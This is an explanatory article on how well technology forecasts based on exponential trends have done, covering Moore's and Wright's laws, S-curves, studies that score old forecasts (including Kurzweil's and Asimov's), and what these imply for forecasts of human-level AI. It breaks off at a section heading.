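# How accurate technology forecasts based on exponential trends have been, and what that means for AI

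## What a trend forecast is

A trend forecast, or trend extrapolation, predicts a quantity by fitting a curve to its past values and extending the curve. People have applied the method to the price of solar panels, the speed of computers and the spread of mobile phones. Some now use it to estimate when human-level AI will arrive, meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Gordon Moore, later head of the chip maker Intel, forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling every two years, and for decades it roughly did. Farmer and Lafond note in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) that forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by about a factor of three for decades.

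Two hand-picked cases cannot show how far to trust trend extrapolation, and these two are different kinds of forecast. Moore extended a trend, whereas Farmer and Lafond use the nuclear figures as an example of what can go wrong with expert opinion. Judging how well extrapolation works requires checking many forecasts, including the ones that missed.

*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) describes trend forecasting as finding the curve that best fits the historical data and extending it into the future. The forecast depends heavily on which curve the forecaster picks. It also depends on whatever has been driving the trend, and *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (National Research Council, 2010) warns that extrapolation becomes harder when those drivers change.

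### Exponential growth

Most of the curves that matter here are exponential. A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage every year, so it adds a larger amount each year. The time it takes to double, called its doubling time, stays the same however large it gets. For growth of $g$ per year, the doubling time is $\ln 2/\ln(1+g)$ years, or about two years at 41% annual growth and about seven at 10%. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, or roughly 3.3 doublings.

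The table compares a quantity that doubles every two years with one that adds half a unit every year.

| Year | Adds 0.5 a year | Doubles every 2 years | Base-10 logarithm of the doubling quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 5 | 16 | 1.20 |
| 12 | 7 | 64 | 1.81 |
| 16 | 9 | 256 | 2.41 |
| 20 | 11 | 1,024 | 3.01 |

The logarithm rises by about 0.60 in every row. An exponential therefore makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios and the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Forecasters like such charts because they can extend the trend with a ruler, but the charts also make large errors look small. If one forecaster assumes a doubling time of two years and another assumes 18 months, their lines start close together, but after 20 years the first predicts growth by a factor of 1,024 and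 the second by a factor of about 10,300.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's original law concerned the number of components on a chip. Researchers have since generalised it into a hypothesis about cost, that the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year:

$$p_t = p_0 e^{\mu t}$$

Here $p_0$ is the cost at the start, $p_t$ is the cost $t$ years later, and $\mu$ is the yearly rate of change, negative if the technology is getting cheaper. Taking logarithms gives $\log p_t = \log p_0 + \mu t$, which is again a straight line, sloping downwards when the cost is falling.

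Solar panels are the usual example. Farmer and Lafond put the price of a watt of solar capacity at 256 dollars in 1956 (about 1,910 in 2013 dollars) and 82 cents in 2013. After inflation, the price fell by a factor of about 2,330, or nearly 13% a year. Since 1980 the average fall has been closer to 10% a year, so even for solar panels the percentage is only roughly constant.

Not every technology follows the general form of Moore's law, so forecasters need data to tell whether a given one does. Over 150 years, the inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated within a factor of about three and ended up about where it began. The cost of electricity from US nuclear plants varies a lot from plant to plant but has generally risen by a factor of two or three.

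Theodore Wright, who studied aeroplane manufacture in the 1930s, tied cost to output instead of the calendar. Wright's law is the hypothesis that cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, that is, of everything made so far:

$$\log p_t = \log p_0 + \omega \log Z_t$$

$Z_t$ is cumulative production, and $p_0$ is now the cost of the first unit. Each doubling of $Z_t$ multiplies the cost by $2^{\omega}$. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimate $\omega$ at −0.380 for solar panels, so each doubling cuts the cost by about 23%. Their estimates imply a cut of about 44% per doubling for transistors and 5% for wind turbines.

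Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) point out in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* that the two hypotheses suggest different explanations of progress. Under the general form of Moore's law, technology improves with time, and nobody can do much to speed it up. Wright's law is commonly read as learning by doing, which means that people learn more as they make more. If that reading is right, a government can bring down the price of a product by buying more of it.

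One would expect such different pictures to yield different forecasts. Usually they don't, and in 1979 Devendra Sahal explained why. Suppose cumulative production itself grows exponentially at a rate $r$, so that $Z_t = Z_0 e^{rt}$. Put that into Wright's law and the result is

$$\log p_t = \text{constant} + \omega r t$$

which is the general form of Moore's law with $\mu = \omega r$. Cost then makes an equally straight line against time and against the logarithm of production, and the data cannot show which relationship is the real one.

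The solar figures from Lafond and colleagues fit Sahal's derivation closely. Cumulative production grew at a rate of 0.318 a year, doubling about every 2.2 years. Multiplying 0.318 by −0.380 gives −0.121, which matches the rate of change in cost estimated from the cost data alone. Wind turbines fit less well, with a product of −0.025 against an estimated −0.038. The derivation assumes steady growth, and cumulative wind production grew far more erratically than solar.

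Steady growth is common, though. Nagy and colleagues looked at 62 technologies and found that cumulative production rose roughly exponentially in almost every one. This is partly because cumulative production is a running total, so one bad year barely changes it. For magnesium, the standard deviation of yearly logarithmic growth is 0.63 for annual production but 0.21 for cumulative production. Given such steady growth, it is not surprising that the two laws are about equally accurate in tests on past data.

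Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when the growth rate of production changes. Suppose the growth rate of cumulative solar production halved, to 0.159 a year. Under Moore's law the price would still fall by 11% a year, but under Wright's law it would fall by only 6%. Someone who expects business as usual can therefore forecast from time alone, without also forecasting production. Someone evaluating a subsidy needs Wright's law, and the forecast holds only if higher production actually lowers costs. Lafond and colleagues state this condition because lower prices may also raise production by increasing sales.

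### S-curves

Exponential growth in the use of a technology has to stop somewhere, if only because the technology runs out of new users. The standard model for this is the S-curve: growth that looks exponential at first, then slows towards a ceiling. Forecasters mostly apply it to how widely people use something, less often to what it costs. The usual formula is the logistic curve, which Wagenvoort (2026) sets out in *A brief exploration of S-curves*:

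$$Q(t) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(t-t_0)}}$$

$L$ is the ceiling, $t_0$ is the date at which the quantity reaches half of it, and $k$ sets the speed of growth. The curve can also be written as $dQ/dt = kQ(1 - Q/L)$, so the proportional growth rate is $k$ multiplied by the share of the ceiling still unfilled. At 1% of the ceiling, the quantity grows at 99% of $k$, and the curve is practically indistinguishable from an exponential. At the halfway point, the growth rate is half of $k$.

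This makes the ceiling very hard to estimate early on, when forecasters most want to know it. If two products each have a million users and a $k$ of 30% a year, but one has a ceiling of 50 million users and the other 500 million, the first is now growing at 29.4% a year and the second at 29.9%. In the data of Lafond and colleagues, the yearly growth of solar panel production has a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, and noise of that size would hide the difference between the two products.

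An S-curve forecast allows for growth to level off, but it can badly underestimate how far growth will go first. Wagenvoort found that standard fitting methods tend to place the curve's ceiling too low, sometimes even when the data already cover 30% of the curve.

A long exponential trend may consist of S-curves. *The real cost of sequencing*, a 2016 paper on genome data, describes Moore's law this way: each innovation in chip-making takes off, matures and levels off, and the sum of these curves looks like one steady trend. If so, the trend lasts as long as new innovations keep replacing old ones, and a line fitted to past data can't be used to predict when that will stop.

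Researchers disagree about how much to rely on S-curves. In *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, Tankwa (2026) argues for treating them as empirical regularities that are useful as summaries and benchmarks, and warns that careless use makes messy, contested processes look inevitable. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) are more confident in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*. They fitted a more flexible S-curve to 120 technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found that point forecasts were typically right to within a factor of two, even when they started from 5% of the eventual level and looked decades ahead. But all 120 technologies are mature, and forecasters don't yet know whether a young technology will follow the same pattern.

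### Three claims in one forecast

A trend forecast can make up to three claims: that a quantity (such as cost per watt or transistor count) will reach a certain value by a certain date, that some event will follow when it does, and that the event will change society. A forecast can be right about one claim and wrong about the next, which matters because few people care about the quantity for its own sake.

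Nagy and colleagues extended a solar price series that ended in 2009. They forecast that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error running from 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with an error running from 0.4 to 11. These are forecasts of a quantity. They also compared the figures with coal power, at roughly 5 cents, but that comparison doesn't establish that power companies will switch once solar is cheaper than coal, which is a claim about an event. The solar price leaves out energy storage, and it is a household price compared with a wholesale one, as they acknowledge. Coal plants could keep running even if the solar price fell as forecast. If the plants did close, the effect on the climate would still depend on transport, heating and heavy industry, which solar prices don't cover.

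Forecasts of human-level AI based on computing power have the same structure. They predict that the computing power used for training will reach some amount, that human-level AI will then appear, and that the economy will then change profoundly. A forecaster could be right about the computing power and wrong about the capabilities it produces, or right about both and wrong about how quickly firms and governments adopt the AI.

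A long, regular data series is good evidence for the claim about the quantity. It is much weaker evidence about the threshold at which an event occurs, because the series usually contains no earlier case of that event. Each step also adds doubt, so a forecaster who is 80% sure of each of the three steps, given the one before, should be only 51% sure of all three.

Wagenvoort, following the UN's climate panel, uses the word "forecast" only for predictions with probabilities attached. A projection works out what would happen under stated assumptions. A scenario is a consistent story about the future with no likelihood attached, so its author was not necessarily wrong if events turn out differently.

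### From air force studies to cost data

Before the Second World War, writers were already discussing how to predict inventions. Lafond's *Forecasting Technological Progress* lists a 1937 paper on the subject by S. C. Gilfillan. Technology forecasting became an organised practice through the US military. General Henry Arnold of the Army Air Forces had the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán assemble a group of scientists and told them to think twenty years ahead about subjects including supersonic aircraft, aircraft without crews and atomic energy. Their report, *Toward New Horizons* (1945), filled some thirty volumes, and the National Research Council considers it arguably the start of modern technology forecasting. A 1963 tribute to von Kármán in Air & Space Forces Magazine, also titled *Toward New Horizons*, called the summary volume "a remarkable blueprint", though a tribute is unlikely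 to list failed forecasts. The U.S. Air Force's *Harnessing the Genie* (1988) traces the later studies on the same model, including summer meetings at Woods Hole in 1957 and 1958 and Project Forecast in 1964.

Von Kármán's group relied on judgement. RAND, a research organisation that began in the late 1940s as an adviser to the Air Force, tried to make such judgement more systematic. In its Delphi method, experts answer a questionnaire separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and may then revise their own. The process repeats for several rounds. For one 1964 study, RAND asked participants for scientific breakthroughs that they thought were both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years.

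Curve-fitting developed alongside this. The S-curve came from outside technology. Benjamin Gompertz devised one version in 1825 to model human mortality, and Pierre-François Verhulst devised another, the logistic curve, in 1838 to model population growth. In 1957 Zvi Griliches fitted S-curves to the spread of hybrid corn across US states. Ralph Lenz's MIT thesis, *A development of explicit methods in technological forecasting*, followed in 1959, and around 1970 John Fisher and Robert Pry used logistic curves to forecast how fast new technologies would replace old ones. By then many private companies were taking up forecasting.

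Researchers did not check the results until much later. As late as 2015, Farmer and Lafond, at Oxford, wrote that only a few papers had tested technological forecasts. Wider testing became possible when Béla Nagy and collaborators at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, built the Performance Curve Database. Nagy and colleagues drew on it for yearly costs and production for their 62 technologies, covering 10 to 39 years each. With such data, a researcher can make a forecast using only the figures up to some past year, then compare it with what happened next. Farmer and Lafond used this approach on 53 technologies to work out how large a forecast's error should be.

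As Lafond and colleagues acknowledge, the database is not a representative sample of technologies, because it draws on cost curves that other researchers had already published. This affects any result based on it. Farmer and Lafond also used only the 53 technologies with a statistically significant rate of improvement, which excluded any whose cost showed no overall trend, as coal's did not. The Oxford group has since begun to study AI too, through a programme at the Oxford Martin School that is collecting data on how quickly AI tools spread and how their capabilities improve.

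## How to score an old forecast

Farmer and Lafond could check their forecasts by arithmetic, because both the forecast and the outcome were numbers in a data series. Most published forecasts are sentences, so someone has to choose which ones to score, work out what they mean and decide whether they came true. These choices can change the score greatly. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer who expects human-level AI by 2029, was 86% accurate by one count and 7% accurate by another.

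A careful scorer collects forecasts without favoring famous ones, establishes the exact wording and date of each, decides what counts as true, has independent judges rate them, and compares the result with a simple baseline. The main studies of old forecasts differ on all of these steps, so their accuracy percentages are hard to compare.

### Collecting the forecasts

Arguments about forecasting usually rely on anecdotes. Muehlhauser (2019) observes in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that people who think long-range forecasting works list a few old forecasts that look prescient, while people who think it doesn't list a few that failed badly. Neither list can be used to calculate a success rate, which requires a set of forecasts chosen without regard to their outcomes.

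One such set comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. It lists 100 technical innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century. Albright scored all 100 in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), so the failures count as much as the successes.

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) covered a wider range of forecasts. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, picked 17 documents with time horizons of at least ten years, including RAND's 1964 Delphi study, United Nations population projections and two NASA outlooks. One document only cited other people's forecasts. The other 16 yielded 769 forecasts, of which 761 were specific enough to check. The researchers verified only 435 of these because they lacked time or reliable data for the rest,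 so the success rates describe forecasts that were fairly easy to check, which may not be typical.

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) searched works from 1990 to 2000 for forecasts of ground warfare in 2020. They collected 81 statements from a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book, an Army project and a novel. The novel is a risky choice because many novels describe future weapons, and a researcher looking back is more likely to remember one that got them right. Kott and Perconti credit it with "uncanny accuracy".

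### Fixing the wording and the date

Some old forecasts need no interpretation. In 1972 someone forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, and anyone can look up whether it did. Muehlhauser contrasts such cases with a 1964 forecast that a "central data storage facility with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet fulfilled that forecast in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

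To keep such readings consistent, Mullins used a dictionary of vague terms. "Several" means four to ten, "significant" growth means more than 15%, and "soon" means within five years. Words such as "will", "likely" and "probably" count as a firm forecast that the event will happen, so a forecaster who thought something 65% likely gets the same penalty for a miss as one who was certain. Statements that something "may" or "could" happen don't count as forecasts.

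Kott and Perconti removed caveats from forecasts. If a source wrote that a technology might be available by 2020 given enough progress in research, they shortened this to a statement that it would be available. This can penalise a cautious author for a miss, or credit a hit to one who never committed to anything. A sentence could therefore count as a hit in their study but be left out of Mullins's.

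Precise wording doesn't help if nobody kept the right statistics. A 1967 forecast said that about 232 million Americans would be aged 14 or over in 2000. Mullins's researchers found two sources to check it against, but the sources disagreed substantially, and one covered only people aged 15 and over.

### Deciding what counts as true

A technology can exist without many people using it. Under Mullins's rules, a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then did not. Kott and Perconti require little more than existence. They count a military forecast as entirely true if, anywhere in the world, a prototype has passed its tests, a company offers the system for sale, or somebody operates it, even experimentally. They argue that armies often wait for a war before they field new weapons, so use would be a poor measure of technical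 progress. Their standard makes sense for someone planning research, but a high score under it does not mean that the forecasters foresaw how armies would be equipped.

Forecast dates need a tolerance too. Mullins counted a forecast as successful if the predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the time between making the forecast and that date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeds if the event happened between 1997 and 2003, while one made in 1970 for 2000 is allowed nine years on either side.

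With this rule, 34% of the ten-year forecasts succeeded, compared with 33% of forecasts for 11 to 20 years ahead and 36% of those for further ahead. Because the window widens with distance, the typical error in the date could triple between a ten-year and a thirty-year forecast without lowering the success rate. The similar rates therefore don't show that distance makes no difference.

An earlier study by the same research group (Fye and colleagues, 2013) applied the same 30% rule to technology forecasts and found a very different pattern. Kott and Perconti report that about 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer-range ones. Since the rule was the same, much of the gap between 14% and Mullins's figures probably comes from which documents the researchers scored.

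### Choosing the judges

Albright gave the Kahn and Wiener list to eight people with scientific backgrounds in industry and universities. They rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"), and a forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45% passed. The forecasts rated most accurate included pervasive business use of computers and cheap worldwide communication. Human hibernation for months or years and the use of nuclear explosives for mining ranked near the bottom.

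The average combines fields with very different accuracy. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field.

*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that Albright's judges differed greatly in how many of the forecasts they thought had come true. They agreed about direct satellite broadcasts to homes but disagreed about "new techniques for keeping physically fit", a much vaguer forecast.

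Kott and Perconti had ten senior Army scientists judge the forecasts, with partial credit for those that were half or mostly true. The scientists made 637 assessments in total, with at least four of them rating each statement independently. When the judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing view rather than the average, giving extra weight to the judges who knew the subject best. They rated overall accuracy as "quite high". Both worked at the Army Research Laboratory, and they argue that such forecasts are useful for planning military research, so judges from outside the Army would have made the result more convincing.

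Mullins's researchers looked for at least two published sources for each outcome, and a senior analyst then reviewed their work. Even so, 41% of the verified forecasts needed moderate or heavy interpretation.

### Comparing with a baseline

A forecaster can score well by predicting only obvious things. To tell how much skill a score represents, we need to know how well someone without that skill would have done on the same questions.

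An old forecast is easy to compare with chance if its questions have a fixed set of answers. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked political experts questions such as whether a country's borders would expand, contract or stay the same, which a random guesser gets right a third of the time. In a small study of mental health care, forecasters predicted in 1981 that nine of 18 possible developments would happen and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) had proved correct. Someone tossing a coin for each would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so the result is somewhat better than luck, but 18 cases are only weak evidence.

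Open-ended forecasts with dates are harder. Mullins imagined a guesser who picks a date at random up to 36 years ahead, for an event that is equally likely to happen in any of the next 59 years. With a tolerance of 30%, a forecast $t$ years ahead has a success window of $1 + 0.6t$ years, so the average chance of a lucky hit is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{36}\sum_{t=1}^{36}\frac{1+0.6t}{59} \approx 0.21$$

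Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, does not find this baseline convincing, and it is artificial. Blind guessing would do worse than 21%, because some forecast events never happen, but an ordinary educated person asked about world population, for example, would probably do much better. Muehlhauser suggests comparing forecasts with a poll of such people taken at the time, or with a straight extension of the previous trend, but old studies rarely have either.

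Mullins's success rates by method look encouraging for trend extrapolation. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

| Method | Verified forecasts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 80 | 38 | 48% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 37 | 15 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 41 | 38% |
| Gaming and scenarios | 133 | 40 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 10 | 16% |

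The study's statistical test can't show that every method beats guessing, as the study concludes. Mullins assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing and checked whether the data ruled this out. Expert opinion passed with a success rate below the 21% baseline for guessing, because the shortfall was small enough to be bad luck. Quantitative trend analysis scored far enough above 21% to support the conclusion for that method, if one accepts the baseline.

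The gap between trends and experts is too large to be due to chance, but it may have little to do with forecasting method. Nearly all the expert forecasts come from RAND's 1964 study. About a quarter of them looked more than 35 years ahead, and all of those failed. Without them, the experts' success rate would be about 22%, still less than half the rate for quantitative trends.

The trend forecasts come from only three documents. Forecasts in a NASA outlook on space succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 43% in a UN study of urban and rural population and 20% in a UN study of agriculture. The gap between the highest and lowest of these rates is wider than the gap between trend forecasts and expert forecasts. About half of the trend forecasts also concern population, which changes slowly, so the 48% success rate partly reflects how predictable population is. Success varied by subject across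 the whole study too, from 41% for population and 37% for technology to 19% (17 of 91) for the economy.

A forecaster's results can also be compared with their stated confidence. Someone who gives each of 100 events a 45% chance and sees 45 of them happen has judged the odds well. Kahn and Wiener were apparently much more confident. They wrote that reputable opinion held each of their 100 innovations to be very likely, and that they would probably agree with it in 90 to 95% of cases. Muehlhauser considers whether they meant something weaker and finds evidence against this in their next list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they rated as even bets, give or take a factor of five. That range runs from odds of 1 to 5 (17%) up to 5 to 1 (83%), so they should have given each of the first 100 a probability above 83%. About 45% of those came true.

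Kahn and Wiener also wrote that their book did not attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser takes this to apply to the book's broad scenarios, not to its technology list. That seems right, since "very likely" is hard to read as anything other than a prediction.

### Ray Kurzweil's 86%

The figure of 86% comes from Peter Diamandis, who co-founded Singularity University with Kurzweil. He wrote that of 147 predictions Kurzweil had made since the 1990s, 115 were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. Without those 12, the figure would be 78%.

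Diamandis cited a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions. An outside scorer later judged the predictions on it exactly as written. Of the 59 he could rate, four were right (7%). Adding a few borderline entries raised this to 7 out of 62 (11%).

The table shows how similar material can produce such different scores. The middle column gives the best case a lenient scorer could make, and the last column gives the strict verdict. The scores for these eight items depend on how they are interpreted, so they are not a representative sample of the list.

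| Prediction and year | Case for counting it as right | Strict verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computers are the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books (2009) | Book-sized computers were common | Wrong: one size out of four |
| People use augmented-reality displays built into eyeglasses (2009) | A few people did | Wrong: pilots had head-mounted displays in 1999, so rare use proves nothing |
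| Interest is growing in massively parallel neural networks and genetic algorithms (2009) | Interest in neural networks jumped in 2012 | Wrong: late, and only half the claim |
| Most people own more than one PC (2019) | True of wealthy people, if phones count | Wrong: they are not most people |
| All students have access to computers (2019) | True in some places | Wrong: not all students |
| A $1,000 computer does a trillion calculations per second (2009) | True of peak speed | Not rated: "calculation" is undefined |
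| People can give their computers spoken commands (2009) | The software existed | Right, though it worked poorly |
| Translation machines are much better and in routine use (2019) | They had improved since 1999 | Right, but hard to get wrong |

A lenient scorer marks eight out of eight predictions correct here, and the strict scorer marks two out of seven. Most of the difference arises because the lenient scorer treats "and" as "or", "most" as "some", and a prototype as a product in general use.

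Strict reading gives no credit for a prediction that was mostly right or slightly late. Kurzweil made the neural network prediction in 1999 for 2009. Under Mullins's rule, it could come true up to three years early or late, so the jump in interest in 2012 would just fall within the window. But no reasonable tolerance would raise 7% to anywhere near 86%, because many of the misses, such as household robots everywhere by 2019, were not close.

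Volunteers organised by the researcher Stuart Armstrong have also scored Kurzweil's 1999 predictions. Karnofsky summarises the results in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. For 2009, about as many predictions were true or weakly true as were false or weakly false. For 2019, false or weakly false predictions outnumbered the others by almost three to one, and 52% of the predictions were flatly false.

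Even these figures depend on how one combines the ratings. About 12% of all the individual ratings for 2019 are "true", but if one first averages the ratings for each of the 105 predictions, only three predictions round to "true". Volunteers could skip predictions, so the pooled figure gives extra weight to those that more people rated. The per-prediction average is the better measure of how many predictions came true, though it also makes "true" a rare result when raters disagree.

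A single percentage also gives equal weight to easy and hard predictions. Kurzweil's correct predictions include that the use of cochlear implants, already rising steadily, would keep growing, and that the global economy would not collapse. The Wikipedia list omits some of his boldest predictions. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to life expectancy every year, which was badly wrong. In 1990 he predicted that a computer would beat the best human chess player by 2000, and one did in 1997.

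### Can anyone judge the record?

Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, thinks the record is good enough to learn from. He had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and people often replied that nobody can foresee events so far ahead. To test that objection, he asked the consultancy Arb Research to score the predictions in the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were known as the "Big Three" of science fiction and were famous for their stories, not for correct predictions.

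Arb searched about a third of the non-fiction by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein. Of the predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, Asimov got 23 of 52 right (44%), Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%. Arb also rated how difficult each prediction was, from things already widely known to things that no existing trend suggested. Of the harder predictions, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24 and Heinlein 1 of 17. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to read documents and look at photographs.

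Karnofsky concludes that people often get 40 to 50% of interesting long-range predictions right, and that their main failing is overconfidence. He expects today's AI forecasts to do better than the three writers' predictions, because the writers put far less effort into theirs. He thinks the AI forecasts would be worth taking seriously even if they did only as well as Asimov's.

The percentages are less reliable than they look. They leave out predictions that Arb found ambiguous or nearly right, and counting those as misses lowers Asimov to 35%, Clarke to 40% and Heinlein to 28%. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually filled in the author's average. Critics also found that Arb had marked as right some statements that could hardly have been wrong, including a passage of mostly questions about computers in professional sport. Heinlein wrote in one place that people would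 probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that they would have conquered it, so one of the two was bound to be right.

A different reader would also have listed different predictions. Spicer, in *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, gave one Asimov article to o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Across repeated runs, o1 found between 12 and 17 predictions. In a representative run, ten matched Arb's, and seven of those ten got the same score. The model's scoring was generally harsher than Arb's.

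Muehlhauser, Karnofsky's colleague, was more pessimistic. He looked for studies that could show how far to trust long-range forecasts, and every study of varied forecasts he found had at least one of several problems. Besides vague wording and missing baselines, he points to how rarely forecasters gave probabilities, without which nobody can tell whether a 50% hit rate reflects good judgement or gross overconfidence. Forecasters also had little reason to be accurate, since hardly anyone planned to check. And very few studies were designed to show what made some forecasts more accurate than others, so a difference in scores between two methods seldom proves that one is better.

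Karnofsky's evidence includes a few specific, non-obvious hits, such as Asimov's prediction about the telephone, and these are enough to make it implausible that nobody can say anything useful about the world 30 years ahead. But the evidence can't support a success rate for forecasts about AI. That would require knowing that the old predictions were about as hard as the new ones, and Arb's scorers had to guess the difficulty.

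### Which scores measure trend extrapolation

Most of these studies provide little evidence about curve-fitting in particular. The Big Three were giving opinions. Kott and Perconti combined sources that used quite different methods, and merged similar statements from different sources, so their result can't be broken down by method. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) is useful as a study of human judgement, but it doesn't test fitted curves. It compared American predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Experts did hardly better than anyone else, and predictions about the effects of technology were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

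Albright attributes the 80% score in computers and communication to steady trends in cost and capability that were already visible in 1967. This is plausible, but he offered the explanation after seeing which field scored highest, and Kahn and Wiener used judgement to make their list, even where trends informed it. A proper test would identify the fields with steady trends before scoring the forecasts.

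Mullins's study scores quantitative trend analysis separately, but that score is based on three documents. In the 2018 data, the method's success rate is significantly higher only than those of expert opinion and scenarios. Mullins reports that in the same group's earlier work on technology forecasts, quantitative trend analysis did significantly better than every other method. Hindcasts, the tests on past data that Farmer and Lafond used, isolate extrapolation much better, though they test only forecasts of a quantity.

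Kurzweil's record shows why that restriction matters. He extended a trend in computing to predict that $1,000 would buy a trillion calculations per second, and this came true if measured by peak speed. Most of his failed predictions also depended on a guess about what people would build with that speed, or whether anyone would want it.

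## Choosing the quantity to extrapolate: the record in computing

Forecasting a quantity instead of an event does not guarantee a good forecast. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001), a joint outlook by engineers from Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States, gave forecasts for the chip industry through 2016. Some were almost exactly right, but others were seven or eight times the actual values.

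| Quantity | Forecast in 2001 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a high-performance processor, 2010 | 2.2 billion | 2.3 billion |
| Transistors on the largest custom chip, 2016 | 16.3 billion | About 15 billion |
| Processor clock speed, 2010 | 11.5 GHz | About 3.5 GHz |
| Processor clock speed, 2016 | 28.8 GHz | About 4 GHz |
| Bits on a mass-produced memory chip, 2016 | 69 billion | About 9 billion |
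| Wafer diameter, 2016 | 450 mm | 300 mm |

The clock speed forecasts come from a copy of the roadmap's table in a talk by Kahng (2002). *Looking to the Future*, an article on a later edition of the roadmap, gives the transistor count and wafer size for 2016. Clock speed is the number of cycles a processor runs each second, and one gigahertz (GHz) is a billion cycles per second. A wafer is the silicon disc that manufacturers cut into chips.

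Even "components per chip" was more than one series, since the roadmap's figures were right for processors and badly wrong for memory.

### Moore's forecasts of 1965 and 1975

In 1965 *Electronics* magazine asked Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, to look ten years ahead. He forecast the number of components per chip that would give the lowest cost per component. Adding components to a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and package over more of them, but it also raises the chance that a defect ruins the whole chip. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Moore put the lowest-cost number at 50 and wrote that it had been doubling roughly every year. He expected another decade of doubling to take it to 65,000 in 1975.

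Moore drew his line through only five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) recalls that the first was a single transistor from 1959 and the last was a circuit of about 60 components that Fairchild had not yet released. Going from 1 to 64 components takes six doublings, and ten more doublings give 65,536.

The most complex chip Moore could cite in 1975 was a new Intel memory chip, built from charge-coupled devices (CCDs), with about 32,000 components. That was half the number he had forecast, but still a very good result for a predicted thousandfold increase. It is equivalent to a doubling time of 13 months instead of 12.

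Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, objects that Moore changed the quantity he was measuring. In 1965 Moore forecast the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component, but in 1975 he plotted the number on the most complex chips on sale. Intel withdrew one of those chips, a CCD memory, within months, so it probably wasn't the cheapest way to buy components. Moore also plotted no chips from 1965 to 1968. Mollick (2006) attributes this gap to Moore's choice to show only chips near the limit of what factories could make, and notes that the missing chips would have fallen below the line.

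Moore's defence, in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995), is that the most complex chips can't have many more components than the chips with the lowest cost per component, because costs rise so steeply beyond that point. That is reasonable, but it doesn't replace the missing data. Although his forecast was accurate for the most advanced chips, nobody seems to have tested it for those with the lowest cost per component.

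His second forecast had a better method behind it. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the growth since 1959 into three factors:

$$20 \times 32 \times 100 = 64{,}000$$

Chips had become 20 times larger, and finer lines had made components 32 times denser. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", which mostly meant removing wasted space. (Tuomi points out that this factor assumes a chip with 64,000 components, but the actual chip had half as many.) Since a CCD memory has almost no wasted space, Moore thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four. He forecast that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by 1980.

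The forecast rate was about right. Without cleverness, the other two factors had produced 640-fold growth in 16 years, a doubling every 21 months, and Moore found in 1995 that chips had since followed almost exactly that slope. But he got the date of the slowdown wrong. He had allowed five years for it because he knew Intel was developing larger CCD memories. Those chips proved too sensitive to stray radiation to sell, and growth slowed at once. His forecast would have been more accurate if he had ignored this inside information and assumed doubling every two years from 1975. Starting from 32,000 components, that gives about a million in 1985, whereas he had forecast several million.

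### Why clock speeds stopped rising

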